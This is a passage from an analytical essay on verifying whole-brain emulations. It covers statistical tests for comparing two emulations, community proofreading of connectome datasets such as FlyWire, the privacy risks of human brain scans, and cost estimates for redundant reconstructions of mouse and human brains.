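A project could instead make many short predictions. It would copy emulation A's complete state into emulation B, run both for 20 milliseconds, compare them, and start again from a later state of A. If λ is 10 per second, chaos enlarges a difference by only about 22% in that time, so a much larger difference suggests that the equations or parameters differ. But B must have a matching variable for everything in A's state. If B represents each neuron in more detail, the project must also choose values for B's extra variables, and that choice can itself cause differences.

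Random numbers complicate these tests. Nolte and colleagues point out that fixing the sequence of random numbers is not enough, because one extra spike uses up a number and so changes the outcome of later spikes at the same synapse. They repeated their test with synapses that used no random numbers. A builder could also tie each random number to a particular synapse and moment, so that an extra spike would not change the numbers used for other spikes.

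A second approach compares distributions over many runs. If a neuron fires 12 times on average after a certain sound in A and 7 times in B, the emulations differ, even if single runs are unpredictable. The same method works for behaviour. On a given morning, one emulation of a person might choose tea when another doesn't, but over a thousand runs of that morning both should choose tea about equally often.

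The two emulations can also be compared by their sensitivity to disturbance. *Firing rate homeostasis counteracts changes in stability of recurrent neural networks*, a study of Alzheimer's disease, describes a simple way to measure it. The researchers ran a model twice with identical input, except that one incoming spike arrived half a millisecond later in the second run. Ten seconds after that, they calculated the correlation R between the neurons' activity in the two runs. The sensitivity, 1 − |R|, is 0 if the disturbance has vanished and 1 if the runs have become unrelated. If A scored near 1 and B near 0, at least one would have the wrong dynamics, even if their average firing rates matched.

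Two emulations with different wiring can also show the same normal activity. Suppose that neuron X drives neuron Y in A, while a third neuron drives both in B. X and Y fire together in either case, but if a project silences X, Y stops firing in A and keeps firing in B. Zanichelli and colleagues want standard evaluations to include responses to controlled disturbances like this one.

A project could apply the same disturbances to both emulations, from extra spikes in a few neurons to the loss of a whole region, as in a stroke. Small disturbances need many repetitions. London and colleagues used 13,000 stimuli in ten neurons to detect the effect of single spikes on neighbouring neurons. Large lesions need fewer repetitions but can hide errors, since removing a region removes any mistakes inside it.

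Finally, a project can compare parameters, such as synaptic strengths, without running the emulations. Chaos does not affect this comparison, and the project can match neurons across emulations built from the same scan. However, the comparison does not show which differences matter. If the builders used different equations for their neurons, the parameters are not comparable, but the project could inject the same series of currents into each isolated neuron and its counterpart and compare how they fire.

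### A precedent from climate modelling

Climate scientists have a similar problem when they move a climate model to a new computer. The atmosphere is chaotic, so the weather changes on every simulated day, and they need to know whether the climate has changed too.

In 2015, Allison Baker and colleagues at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research published an ensemble consistency test for this purpose, which works as follows:

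1. They run the trusted version 151 times for one simulated year, with a difference of about 10⁻¹⁴ degrees in the starting temperatures. The runs have different weather but the same climate.
2. For each run, they calculate the global yearly average of about 120 quantities, such as wind and cloud cover.
3. Many of these quantities rise and fall together, so they combine them into uncorrelated mixtures called principal components and keep 50.
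4. They run the new version three times and calculate the same 50 components. A component fails if it is more than two standard deviations from the trusted average in at least two of the three runs. The new version fails if at least three components do.

If the components were independent and normally distributed, a correct new version would fail about 0.35% of the time. The rule allows a few odd results, which is sensible because 50 components will nearly always include some.

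For brain emulations, the quantities compared might be firing rates, response times and choices. Neither emulation, A or B, would be a trusted reference, so a project would have to check B against A's runs and A against B's. If it checked only B against A, and A's behaviour varied widely from run to run, B could pass because almost any result would fall within A's range.

Global averages would be too coarse for an emulation, just as group statistics were in the comparison of NEST and SpiNNaker. But testing every neuron separately is also difficult, because 151 runs yield at most 150 components, and even a fly's brain has hundreds of times that many neurons. B could differ from A in a pattern that never varied between A's runs, and the components would not show it. The project should therefore also measure how much of B's activity the components leave unexplained.

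### A scale with three distances

The size of a difference between A and B means little on its own. It needs comparing with the difference between two runs of A, which is the least anyone could expect, and with the difference between A and an emulation of another person, C. If d is the distance on some measure, B's position on the scale is:

(d_AB − d_AA) ÷ (d_AC − d_AA)

A position of 0 means that B differs from A no more than a rerun of A does, and 1 means that B differs from A as much as another person does. The numbers in the table are invented.

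| Measure | Two runs of A | A and B | A and another person | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reaction time | 4 ms apart | 6 ms | 44 ms | 0.05 |
| Different answers to 100 questions about the person's past | 3 | 12 | 93 | 0.10 |
| Average firing rate of the cortex | 0.10 spikes per second apart | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

The firing rate is a poor test of whether B is the right person, because people barely differ on it in this example, so an emulation of a stranger would nearly pass. The differences are also so small that the position of 0.50 could easily be due to chance. The questions about the past are much more informative. A position of 0.10 on them could be serious, because B may have lost or changed about a tenth of the person's memories.

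Parts of this scale are already in use. Nolte and colleagues used unrelated runs of one model as their standard of comparison, and Yad and Nabila used the difference between flies.

The comparison between two runs of A should include all the ordinary variation within one person. Restarting A from a single saved state shows only noise, but a living person also has good and bad days, so some runs should start from different days of the emulated person's life. C should come from the same builder as A, or the third distance would mix differences between people with differences between builders.

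### Functional tests of the person

In *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (2025), Linssen and Koene of the Carboncopies Foundation propose measuring an emulation by its profile across many standard tests. They define fidelity as how closely the emulation's characteristics match those of the original person.

Some of the tests Linssen and Koene suggest measure properties of the network, such as firing rates, the gaps between spikes, and responses to stimulation. Others are psychological. The N-back test measures working memory by asking a person to respond when the current item in a series matches the one shown N steps earlier. The Stroop test measures attention by asking them to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Linssen and Koene also suggest tests of personal memories and professional skills, which are probably the most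 useful for telling one person from another. They warn that missing synapses in a reconstruction could erase or distort memories, much as amnesia does.

An emulation should match the original person, even where that lowers its test scores. If the person had dyslexia, the emulation should have it too. An emulation with a better memory than the original would be less faithful, even if its owner preferred it.

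Linssen and Koene want each test checked for reliability, for example by splitting it into halves and comparing the results. They also suggest running variants of an emulation with different time steps or numerical precision as a reference point. This would be an easy way to see whether a test detects faults. If an emulation with a deliberately coarse time step scores the same as the original, then a match between A and B on that test is little evidence about their time steps.

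Linssen and Koene expect that being uploaded would change somebody's personality and goals, which would complicate comparing an emulation with the living person. They suggest testing immediately after uploading, before the experience has had much effect. The change should largely cancel out when comparing A with B, because both would go through it. To compare either with the person, a project would also need the person's scores from before death, ideally from several sessions to show how much they varied.

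Linssen and Koene acknowledge that there is no agreed set of tests and that it is unclear which scores would be good enough. They write that even a comprehensive set would be "a necessary, but not sufficient criterion".

### Showing that two emulations are equivalent

A test with few runs can miss a large difference between the emulations, so finding no statistically significant difference in such a test does not show that they are equivalent.

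Suppose that reaction times vary by a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds between runs, and that a project considers a difference of up to 10 milliseconds harmless. It runs A and B ten times each and finds that B is slower by 15 milliseconds on average. This difference isn't statistically significant, but the 90% confidence interval for the true difference runs from −16 to 46 milliseconds, so B could be slower than A by much more than 10 milliseconds.

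If the project runs each emulation 1,000 times and finds a difference of 4 milliseconds, with an interval from about 1 to 7, the difference is statistically significant. But this time the project has good evidence that the emulations are equivalent for its purposes, because the whole interval lies within the 10-millisecond margin.

Equivalence testing starts from the assumption that the emulations differ by more than the margin. To reject that assumption, the data must pass two tests, one showing that B isn't more than 10 milliseconds slower than A and the other that it isn't more than 10 milliseconds faster. If each test allows a 5% chance of error, passing both is the same as having the 90% confidence interval for the difference entirely inside the margin. Drug regulators use this method for generic medicines. They normally require the 90% interval for the ratio between the generic's and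 the original's concentrations in the blood to lie between 80% and 125%.

Somebody has to set the margin before seeing the results, or the project could choose one that its emulations happen to pass. The three distances can help bound it. A margin smaller than the variation between the person's own good and bad days would be needlessly strict, and one close to the difference between two people would be far too lax. Between those limits, the choice depends on what people value, which no experiment can decide. For example, one person might accept losing 1% of their memories and another might not.

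The number of runs needed depends heavily on the margin. In the example, if A and B really were identical, the project would need about 275 runs of each for an 80% chance of showing that they match within the 10-millisecond margin. Halving the margin to 5 milliseconds would raise the number to about 1,100 runs of each.

Testing many measures also takes more runs. With 50 independent measures, testing each for a significant difference at the 5% level would produce two or three false alarms on average, even between identical emulations. Requiring equivalence on all 50 avoids these false alarms, and the chance of wrongly approving a B that exceeds the margin on any measure stays at 5% or below. But if each measure had only an 80% chance of passing, identical emulations would almost never pass all of them. If every measure were as variable relative to its margin as reaction time is, the project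 would need about 650 runs of each emulation to give identical emulations an 80% chance of passing everything.

Emulations are better suited to repeated testing than people, who remember the last test and improve with practice. A project can restart an emulation from the same state each time. But running a human emulation hundreds of times, or damaging copies of it to compare the effects of lesions, might itself be wrong. Linssen and Koene note that there is no agreement on the moral status of an emulated person.

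### What a match can miss

Tests that last minutes reveal little about slow learning. Suppose that B's synapses weaken by 0.1% a day more than A's because its learning rule is slightly wrong. Nobody would notice after a day, but after a year B's synapses would be about 31% weaker than A's. Linssen and Koene raise a similar concern, that running an emulation for a long time with too little detail could gradually damage it. Zanichelli and colleagues rate models partly by how long they can learn, on a scale from seconds through days to years. A project with enough computing power could run both emulations at 1,000 times real time, so that a simulated year would take about nine hours. It would also have to simulate a year of varied experience, since learning depends on what happens to a person.

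Rare situations are hard to cover for a different reason, because the emulations might match in every situation the project tested and still differ in others. When Nolte and colleagues raised the calcium level in their model, which strengthens some synapses more than others, the network's activity became more orderly up to a critical point and then abruptly switched to bursts in which large numbers of neurons fired together. Two emulations with slightly different synapses could match at normal calcium levels, but one might reach this point at a lower level than the other. If something similar happens in a whole brain, one emulated person might have a seizure under stress while the other does not.

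A project can look for such differences by varying conditions, for example by changing the calcium level, depriving the emulations of sleep or giving them simulated drugs, and comparing the point at which each one's behaviour changes. This would still miss differences that appear only under conditions nobody thought to try.

Two emulations can also pass every comparison because they are wrong in the same way. If both builders used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, A and B might stay synchronized for minutes and recover identically from small disturbances that the living brain would have amplified. Both might also leave out the same hormones and so react to bad news with the same unnatural calm. B would score 0 on the three-distance scale, because the scale only measures how far B is from A.

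To detect this, a project has to also compare both emulations with the living person. It could check whether A and B each differ from the person's earlier test results and recordings by more than the person varied between sessions. Some of the best tests, such as silencing a particular neuron or removing a region, would have no human record to compare with, because nobody would have done that to the person while they were alive.

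## Open scan data and community proofreading

A project can also publish its scan and let strangers look for mistakes. Fly researchers have done this since 2018, when Zheng and colleagues put the FAFB images into the public domain. People outside that team have since made millions of corrections and found errors that the team had missed, but they examine some parts of the brain much more closely than others. Publishing a human brain scan would raise a further problem, because the data might be enough for a stranger to run an emulation of the person.

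### The FlyWire community

At first, laboratories used a shared website to trace FAFB neurons by hand, each following the circuits it was studying. Two groups, including FlyWire, then segmented the images automatically. Correcting an automatic segmentation is 10 to 100 times faster than tracing by hand. FlyWire opened its version to any fruit fly researcher soon after the project began in 2019. Its founders cite the Bermuda Principles of 1996, under which the Human Genome Project released new sequences every day.

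*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* reports that hundreds of people from more than 50 laboratories joined FlyWire's proofreading, and that over 200 of them made more than 100 edits each. Laboratories mostly corrected the neurons they wanted to study. Paid teams at Princeton and Cambridge, helped by two contractors, did most of the rest. Volunteers came from Eyewire, an online game in which players trace neurons in mouse and zebrafish tissue. FlyWire invited the game's top 100 players, who later wrote software plug-ins and a visual guide to cell types.

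Newcomers practised in a "sandbox", a complete copy of the data, and a coordinator tested them before they could edit the real reconstruction. Professional proofreaders practised on an average of more than 200 cells each, and the team scored test cells against ground truth. Version 783, the release that most researchers now use, took 3,013,513 edits, or 33 person-years of work at an average of 79 seconds per edit.

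### Recording and reversing edits

*CAVE* (Dorkenwald, Schneider-Mizell and colleagues, 2025) describes the software that manages these edits. The software stores each neuron as a network of supervoxels, small clumps of voxels. To merge two fragments, a proofreader draws a line between them and the software adds a link. To split a neuron, the proofreader marks points on either side of the false join and the software works out which links to cut.

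CAVE records who made each edit and keeps each neuron's whole history, so anyone can look up the reconstruction at any past moment. If a merge is wrong, another user can split the neuron again. One edit can reassign thousands of synapses, but the history lets researchers reproduce published results using the version originally analysed. For example, *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* analysed version 630 of FlyWire, which has 127,978 neurons. Version 783 has 139,255, largely because it adds light-sensing cells.

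The records also let researchers credit proofreaders. *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster* acknowledges by name the people who made more than 1,000 edits to the neurons in its pilot study.

Credit influences what people choose to check. Phelps and Mark (2021), in *Automated reconstruction proofreading and data ownership guidelines*, set out rules for FANC, a map of a female fly's nerve cord. A laboratory announces which neurons it plans to correct and gets priority to publish what it finds. Other laboratories may still correct those neurons, but they should not expect authorship for corrections they make while exploring. Laboratories therefore have more reason to finish their own circuits than to find mistakes in somebody else's.

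Open editing also allows new errors. If a proofreader attaches a branch to the wrong neuron, later users see the result as finished work. If one in a thousand of FlyWire's edits had introduced an unnoticed error, the connectome would contain about 3,000 such errors. As a partial safeguard, FlyWire saved the state of each neuron when a user marked it complete, and expert proofreaders later reviewed neurons that had changed substantially since then.

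### Proofreading before release

Scheffer and colleagues took the opposite approach with the hemibrain. They proofread the whole volume before releasing it because they thought many groups tracing their own circuits produced "inconsistent coverage", with some regions well reconstructed and others missing. Similarly, Berg and colleagues employed 29 expert proofreaders for three years before the male fly project's first public release in October 2025.

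Closed teams also favour some regions over others. In the hemibrain's ellipsoid body, part of the fly's navigation centre, 81% of receiving sites have a traced neuron at both ends of the connection, compared with 19% in the lateral horn, which processes smells. Scheffer and colleagues chose the hemibrain volume partly for its navigation and memory circuits, though some regions may also be harder to trace.

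FlyWire depended heavily on systematic paid work. Its professional teams corrected every central brain segment that had a nucleus, then worked through the remaining segments in order of synapse count. Without them, FlyWire would probably have had the patchy coverage that Scheffer and colleagues criticised.

The main difference is therefore that FlyWire's users could correct errors while the map was still being made, whereas hemibrain users had to wait. Scheffer and colleagues later issued an improved version and kept the old one online. The male fly map has changed little since its release. HHMI Janelia's *Release notes* (2026) list only "minor proofreading changes" and refined annotations for the June 2026 version. The first release may have been nearly right, or few people may have rechecked it.

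### Public mouse and human cortex

MICrONS, the mouse cortex dataset, is also public while proofreading continues. Bae and colleagues count 1,046,656 edits by 16 September 2024. By then proofreaders had worked on the axons of 1,433 neurons, or 1.7% of the 84,035 the team had separated from one another. An axon can need 100 to 1,000 edits, and a full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 a week, so one axon takes about a day to two weeks.

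Outside researchers can ask for particular cells to be proofread. In the scheme's first period, proofreaders extended the axons of 109 neurons and labelled the targets of 73,000 synapses, according to MICrONS Explorer's *Virtual Observatory of the Cortex*. The June 2026 release added more newly proofread cells (MICrONS Explorer, 2026).

H01, a cubic millimetre of human temporal cortex, came from a 45-year-old epilepsy patient. Its users also proofread it through CAVE, but they have finished much less of it.

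| Dataset | Who proofreads | Work done | When outsiders could first see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlyWire | Laboratories, paid teams, volunteers | 3.0 million edits | During proofreading |
| Hemibrain | The project's own team | More than 50 person-years | After proofreading |
| Male fly | 29 experts | 44 person-years | After proofreading |
| MICrONS | Laboratories, paid teams, software | 1.05 million edits; 1.7% of neurons have proofread axons | During proofreading |
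| H01 | Laboratories and proofreaders | 104 of about 16,000 neurons fully proofread | During proofreading |

### What outsiders find and what they overlook

The best argument for openness is that outsiders know things the original team does not, which is how FlyWire members noticed that FAFB was reversed left to right. Researchers who study blood vessels have also used H01, and *Ultrastructure of precapillary sphincters and the neurovascular unit* reports that the sample's vessels have collapsed and that the glial cell endings around them are swollen. Someone tracing neurons would have little reason to report this, but a project emulating the tissue would need to know how well it was preserved.

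Outsiders also contribute new data, including FlyWire's synapse detections and transmitter predictions, and public data made Yad and Nabila's comparison of synapse detectors possible.

However, outsiders spend little time on neurons that nobody is studying. MICrONS researchers fully proofread 85 excitatory neurons for one study and only the dendrites of 1,188 for another, because the two studies had different requirements. MICrONS Explorer's *Proofreading and Data Quality* describes some cells as very well proofread and others as "virtually untouched".

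Cells that have not been proofread can contain serious errors. In the original MICrONS segmentation, more than 10,000 pairs of excitatory neurons seemed to share at least four synapses. *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* reports that software classified about 97% of these pairs as merge errors. A search for strong connections in the raw segmentation would therefore have returned mostly errors.

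Experienced users avoid this problem by ignoring unproofread cells. In one analysis of connections between layer 5 pyramidal cells in the mouse cortex, *Spatial continuity of neurons explains non-random network architecture* used only the 189 neurons whose axons and dendrites had both passed manual proofreading. This makes the analysis more reliable, but errors in the other cells go unnoticed. Automated proofreading could cover the cells more evenly, although it would introduce errors of its own.

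Open proofreading also produces only one reconstruction, however many people take part. FlyWire's users all started from the same segmentation and saw the results of earlier edits. They are therefore not the independent checkers that capture-recapture requires. Once one user fixes an error, nobody else can find it, so the project can't use the overlap between users to estimate how many errors remain.

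A project could cross-check proofreading by giving two groups separate copies of the same segmentation, much like FlyWire's sandbox, and comparing their edits. Both groups would still inherit any mistake that looked correct in the original segmentation. They might also be unable to repair a merge inside a single supervoxel, since Dorkenwald and colleagues list splitting supervoxels as a feature that CAVE still needs.

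### The case for keeping a human scan secret

Today's public human data reveal little about anybody's mind. H01 covers about a millionth of a brain. *The Extremely Brilliant Brain* offers microscopic images of a human brain for anyone to download and reuse, but they are far too coarse to show synapses.

A complete scan of a person's brain at synaptic resolution might contain their memories. Nobody has read a memory from such a scan, but if an accurate emulation is possible, the scan would hold much of what a builder needs. Anyone with the data, a capable builder and enough computing power could emulate the person. They could make thousands of copies, interrogate them or mistreat them without anyone else knowing.

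Publication is also irreversible. Images that are unusable at release might be easy to use 30 years later. The donor could consent to publication, but would be consenting to uses that nobody can yet describe. The donor's memories would also include the secrets of people who had not consented.

The wiring map may need stricter protection than the images, because it would be far easier to steal and a thief would not need to repeat the reconstruction. By the estimate given earlier, a human scan would fill around 2,000 exabytes, which very few organisations could copy. If a brain has 100 trillion synapses and each takes ten bytes to list, the map would fill one petabyte, about a two-millionth as much.

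### The case for openness

Keeping outsiders away from a scan can harm the emulated person as well as protect them, because they have the most to lose from an undetected error, such as one that erases memories. It would also leave the checking to people chosen by the builders or their employers, who may have an interest in a good result. Secrecy also does not prevent misuse by whoever holds the scan, since a company with the only copy could run the person in private as easily as a thief could.

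Chance discoveries would be the hardest to replace. Before anyone suspected that FAFB was reversed, a project choosing reviewers would have had no particular reason to pick experts on the asymmetric body.

### Partial substitutes for release

Several arrangements would keep some of the benefits of openness without publishing the whole scan. The table's entries are inferences, because nobody has scanned a whole human brain in enough detail to need such arrangements.

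| Arrangement | What outsiders could still check | What they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted reviewers | Any part of the scan they may see | Errors outside the reviewers' expertise |
| Sealed computing environment | The whole scan, with their own software | Problems that take more time or access than the operator allows |
| Published fingerprints | Whether anyone has altered or swapped the images | Errors already in the images when the project recorded them |
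| Open methods and test brains | The software and procedures, by anyone | Faults peculiar to this person's scan |
| Small public samples | Local errors, such as missed synapses | Errors in long axons and in overall layout |

Some projects already vet their reviewers. Fish1.5's *navigation proofreading*, for a zebrafish dataset, requires people to apply for an account and gives those who are not yet confident view-only access while they train. *Connectome of a human foveal retina* describes a dataset that people can proofread only with permission. For a brain emulation, someone other than the builder should choose the reviewers, including specialists in subjects that seem to have little to do with wiring, such as blood vessels.

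In a sealed computing environment, reviewers run their own software on the data, using machines that the project isolates from the internet, and an operator inspects anything that leaves. Community proofreading might work there too, since Dorkenwald and colleagues say that every component of CAVE could run on local servers, and CAVE already limits each user to viewing, editing or neither. But the operator could block an embarrassing finding by calling it private, so an outside body would need to hear appeals.

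A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single voxel gives a different string, and nobody can feasibly make another file with the same one. A project could fingerprint each image as it left the microscope, combine the fingerprints in pairs until one remained, and publish that one. It could later give a reviewer an image and a short list of intermediate fingerprints, which the reviewer could check against the published one to confirm that the image belonged to the original set. For 2,000 exabytes in one-megabyte pieces, the list would have 51 entries.

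Fingerprints would also show that two builders had received identical images, or that a builder had not changed its reconstruction after seeing a rival's. They would not show that the images were correct, since FAFB's reversed images would have had valid fingerprints.

If the methods were open and the test brains came from animals, or from people who had agreed to full publication, anyone could study the builders in detail. This is probably the best way to find software weaknesses, because a diverse community could look for them. But the FAFB reversal happened while a team was imaging one particular brain, so outsiders could have tested the same software on other brains for years without finding it.

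Small samples would help with faults of that kind only if the faults were visible locally. Suppose a project published 1,000 random cubes of the scan, each 10 micrometres wide, after the builders had locked their reconstructions. Mammalian cortex has fewer than one synapse per cubic micrometre, so the cubes would contain fewer than a million synapses. Outsiders could use them to estimate how often the builders missed a synapse. The cubes would make up about a billionth of the brain and be too scattered to reveal much about the person. However, they would not show whether a long axon reached the right place or whether left and right were reversed.

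A running emulation could decide for itself whether to allow wider release of the scan data. But a project should check the reconstruction before running it, and an emulation with serious errors might not answer as the original person would have.

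## What redundancy costs for a mouse and a human brain

A second reconstruction can use the same scan, so its cost depends on which later steps a project has to repeat. For a mouse brain at the prices of a few years ago, a second reconstruction would nearly double the total cost, because human proofreading is the most expensive step. If software did most of the proofreading, a second reconstruction would raise the total by about half.

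### A formula for the bill

With N builders, the total cost is:

C(N) = S + D + N × (R + P + E) + (N − 1) × A

The project pays once to prepare and scan the brain (S) and to store the images (D). Each builder needs its own alignment and segmentation (R), proofreading (P) and test runs of the finished emulation (E). Every builder after the first also adds the cost of settling disagreements (A), so adding a builder costs R + P + E + A. R has to cover separate software and training labels, because a builder that reused the first builder's would repeat many of its mistakes.

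Most published figures for the mouse come from *Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report from the British health research charity Wellcome. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026), an essay, gives the report's estimates as $200 to 300 million for imaging and $7 to 21 billion for proofreading. Imaging would take twenty electron microscopes about five years. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) adds $400 million a year for two years of alignment and segmentation, and more than $1 billion to store the raw images in the cloud.

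### How much proofreading a mouse brain needs

Proofreading is the largest and least certain cost. FlyWire took an estimated 33 person-years, according to UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*, and the male fly connectome took 44. Both work out to about half an hour per neuron. At that rate, a mouse's 70 million neurons would take about 17,500 person-years.

Mouse neurons are much larger than a fly's, and Wellcome estimates that proofreading a mouse brain would take roughly 100,000 person-years with 2023 technology. That allows less than three hours per neuron. Schons writes that proofreading one mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. At that rate, the whole brain would take 1.4 million person-years. Wellcome may have assumed less thorough proofreading, or the 40 hours may describe unusually complete work.

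Automation has lowered these estimates considerably. Google's PATHFINDER proposes ways to join fragments of neurons, then scores whether the resulting shapes look like real neurons. According to *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026), MoGen's synthetic neurons would reduce PATHFINDER's errors by 4.4%, saving 157 person-years of proofreading on a whole mouse brain. If effort is proportional to the number of errors, correcting all of PATHFINDER's errors would take about 3,600 person-years.

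A second calculation gives nearly the same answer. Schons credits PATHFINDER with proofreading 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024) puts the mouse brain at about 500 cubic millimetres, so proofreading all of it at that rate would take 7.4 million hours, or about 3,700 person-years. The match suggests that the hourly rate describes a person checking PATHFINDER's output, not the software working alone. The match doesn't confirm the estimate, because both numbers come from work on the same system.

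The estimate also extrapolates a long way. Rieger et al. measured the 4.4% on axons from one piece of mouse cortex, with 263 axons set aside for validation. Long axons in other regions, or in damaged tissue, may be harder to trace. *ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, June 2026) still called proofreading the rate-limiting step in mapping synapses.

### One, two and three reconstructions

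The calculation below uses these figures for the mouse and an assumed cost of $100,000 per person-year. I chose that cost so that 100,000 person-years would come to $10 billion, which is within Wellcome's range.

| Term | Cost for a mouse brain | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning (S) | $0.3 billion | Top of Wellcome's range |
| Storing raw images (D) | $1 billion | Payne's minimum |
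| Alignment and segmentation (R) | $0.8 billion | Payne's $400 million a year for two years |
| Proofreading by people (P) | $10 billion | 100,000 person-years at $100,000 |
| Proofreading after PATHFINDER (P) | $0.36 billion | 3,600 person-years at $100,000 |
| Adjudication (A) | 10% of P | Invented |
| Test runs (E) | Under $0.1 million | 650 hours on 20 graphics processors at an invented $2 an hour each |

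A human brain's volume is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, or 2,400 times that of a mouse brain. Multiplying every term except the test runs by 2,400 gives a crude estimate of the human cost at the same unit prices.

| | Mouse, proofread by people | Mouse, mostly automated | Human, proofread by people | Human, mostly automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reconstruction | $12.1 billion | $2.5 billion | $29 trillion | $5.9 trillion |
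| Two reconstructions | $23.9 billion | $3.7 billion | $57 trillion | $8.8 trillion |
| Three reconstructions | $35.7 billion | $4.9 billion | $86 trillion | $11.6 trillion |
| Largest part of each extra one | Proofreading, 85% | Alignment and segmentation, 67% | Proofreading, 85% | Alignment and segmentation, 67% |

When people do the proofreading, three reconstructions cost almost three times as much as one. Automation cuts the ratio to about two, and computing replaces labour as the main cost of an extra builder. If a mouse neuron costs $1,000 to proofread, as Schons reports, P rises to $70 billion and everything else in the first column is negligible by comparison.

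Proofreading only the places where two automatic reconstructions differ would save most of the second proofreading cost (P), but it would leave every mistake they share uncorrected.

Proofreading a human brain map by hand would take 240 million person-years, and the automated version would cost roughly a fifth of annual US GDP. Nobody would map a human brain even once unless prices fell a long way.

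Zanichelli and colleagues project that the cost per neuron will fall to about $1 by 2030, compared with roughly $35 in the automated mouse column. At $1, a mouse brain would cost $70 million and a human brain $86 billion. Payne expects the cost for a mouse to fall a hundredfold through cheaper light microscopes, more efficient segmentation and the barcodes that his organisation, E11 Bio, is developing. Schons, who led the 2025 report on brain emulation, expects a first mouse map to cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and later ones tens of millions, if proofreading is essentially automated. He multiplies by 1,000 for a human brain, which gives about $100 billion for the first and tens of billions for each later one.

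These forecasts come largely from people who build the tools or argue for funding the field. If Schons is right, extra reconstructions would cost much less than the first, since he attributes the high initial cost mainly to microscopes. His price for a later map also includes preparing new tissue, which a second reconstruction of the same scan would not need. At $30 billion for each extra reconstruction, three reconstructions of a human brain would cost about $160 billion, not counting adjudication and developing separate software.

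### Storing and moving a second copy

The formula assumes that all builders read one stored copy of the images. If each builder had its own copy, D would be multiplied by N. For a mouse, another copy in the cloud would add at least $1 billion, almost as much as an automated second reconstruction.

Estimates of the data volume differ by a factor of two or more. Schons gives 500 petabytes (500 million gigabytes) for Wellcome's mouse scan, about half the figure from the 2025 report's method. For a human brain, that method gives around 2,000 exabytes, but Google's *Mouse brain research is helping us better understand human minds* suggests hundreds of exabytes. The estimates are probably based on different resolutions or amounts of compression.

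Moving a copy is harder than paying for it. Over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection, the mouse images (500 petabytes) would take about 15 months to transfer and the human images (2,000 exabytes) about 5,000 years. Shipping the human images instead would take 67 million 30-terabyte drives. Compressing the human images by a factor of 128, at some risk to faint details, would cut the transfer to 40 years, or to five months over 100 such connections.

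Wellcome expects only a handful of centres worldwide to image a whole mouse brain, and the later software stages to be spread more widely. Running all the builders at the imaging centre would avoid transferring the data, but one operator would then control them all and could let them communicate or interfere with their results.

Payne suggests avoiding most of the storage bill by processing images as they arrive and keeping only a compact representation. This would suit a project with one builder, but if there were several, they would all have to be ready before scanning began, because the original images would not be available to a builder developed later. For a mouse, a centre could send the images to several builders at once, since 500 petabytes over five years averages about 3 gigabytes per second. However, the raw images would no longer exist if an adjudicator needed them to settle a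 dispute.

### Rebuilding a random sample

If a second builder reconstructs only a random 1% of the mouse brain's volume, the extra cost is about $118 million with human proofreading and $12 million with automation.

The size of the sample matters more than its share of the brain. Suppose a fraction p of the first builder's synapses are wrong, and a checker examines n of them at random. The chance of finding no errors is:

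(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If the error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n random samples is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So if the checker finds no errors, the project can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n, or one in a thousand for 3,000 samples. The same rule applies to a fly and a human, as long as the sample is a small part of the whole. If the checker finds one error, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and with three errors it rises to about 7.8/n.

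If a human brain has 100 trillion synapses, an error rate of one in a thousand would still leave 100 billion of them wrong. Showing that fewer than a million were wrong would require checking about 300 million sampled synapses without finding an error.

The rule also requires independent samples, but synapses from one small block share the same staining and damage. Suppose a project checks 100 synapses in each of 1,000 blocks, and errors within a block have a correlation of 0.05. By the formula for the effective number of versions, each block is equivalent to about 17 independent synapses, so the 100,000 synapses are equivalent to about 17,000. If the project finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 1 in 5,600, whereas treating all 100,000 synapses as independent would give 1 in 33,000.

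To find mistakes in long axons, the project should sample whole neurons instead of blocks. At Schons's estimate of 40 hours per neuron, retracing 3,000 mouse neurons from the images would take 60 person-years, or about $6 million at the price assumed above. That is a small price for knowing whether more than one neuron in a thousand is wrong. The second tracer, whether a person or a builder, has to make different mistakes from the first, or the error count will be too low.

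### Where a sample fails

Random sampling measures common errors well but is poor at finding rare ones. If ten disastrous mistakes are scattered through a brain, checking a random 1% of its volume will miss all ten about 90% of the time.

Small structures are easy to miss too. Suppose a cluster of 50,000 neurons controls breathing. A random sample of a million human neurons would probably include none from the cluster, which makes up less than one in a million of the brain's neurons. The overall error rate could look excellent even if the emulation had no working breathing reflex.

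The usual remedy is to divide the brain into regions and sample each one separately. Checking 3,000 neurons in each of 1,000 regions would take 60,000 person-years at the mouse rate, and more for the larger human neurons. The project should have every builder reconstruct the most critical circuits completely, because a few errors there could matter more than millions elsewhere. Even complete reconstruction would miss a fault that affects the whole scan without looking wrong anywhere, such as the left-right reversal in FAFB.

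Redundant reconstruction can also focus on the locations where builders are least confident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the least certain 5% of locations contain 80% of a builder's errors. Rebuilding only those locations in an automated mouse reconstruction would cost about $60 million instead of $1.2 billion, and would find most of the errors that a full rebuild could.

Huang and colleagues report that the Autoproof network would have achieved 90% of the value of one fly proofreading task while cutting its cost by 80%. Without it, proofreaders would have spent most of their time rejecting wrong joins.

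Selecting by uncertainty misses the mistakes a builder makes confidently. A project therefore also needs to check a random sample of the confident 95%, and 3,000 checks without an error would put the error rate there below one in a thousand. If the checks found errors, the confidence scores would be unreliable, and the project would have to rebuild more than it had planned.

### The cost of running several copies of one person

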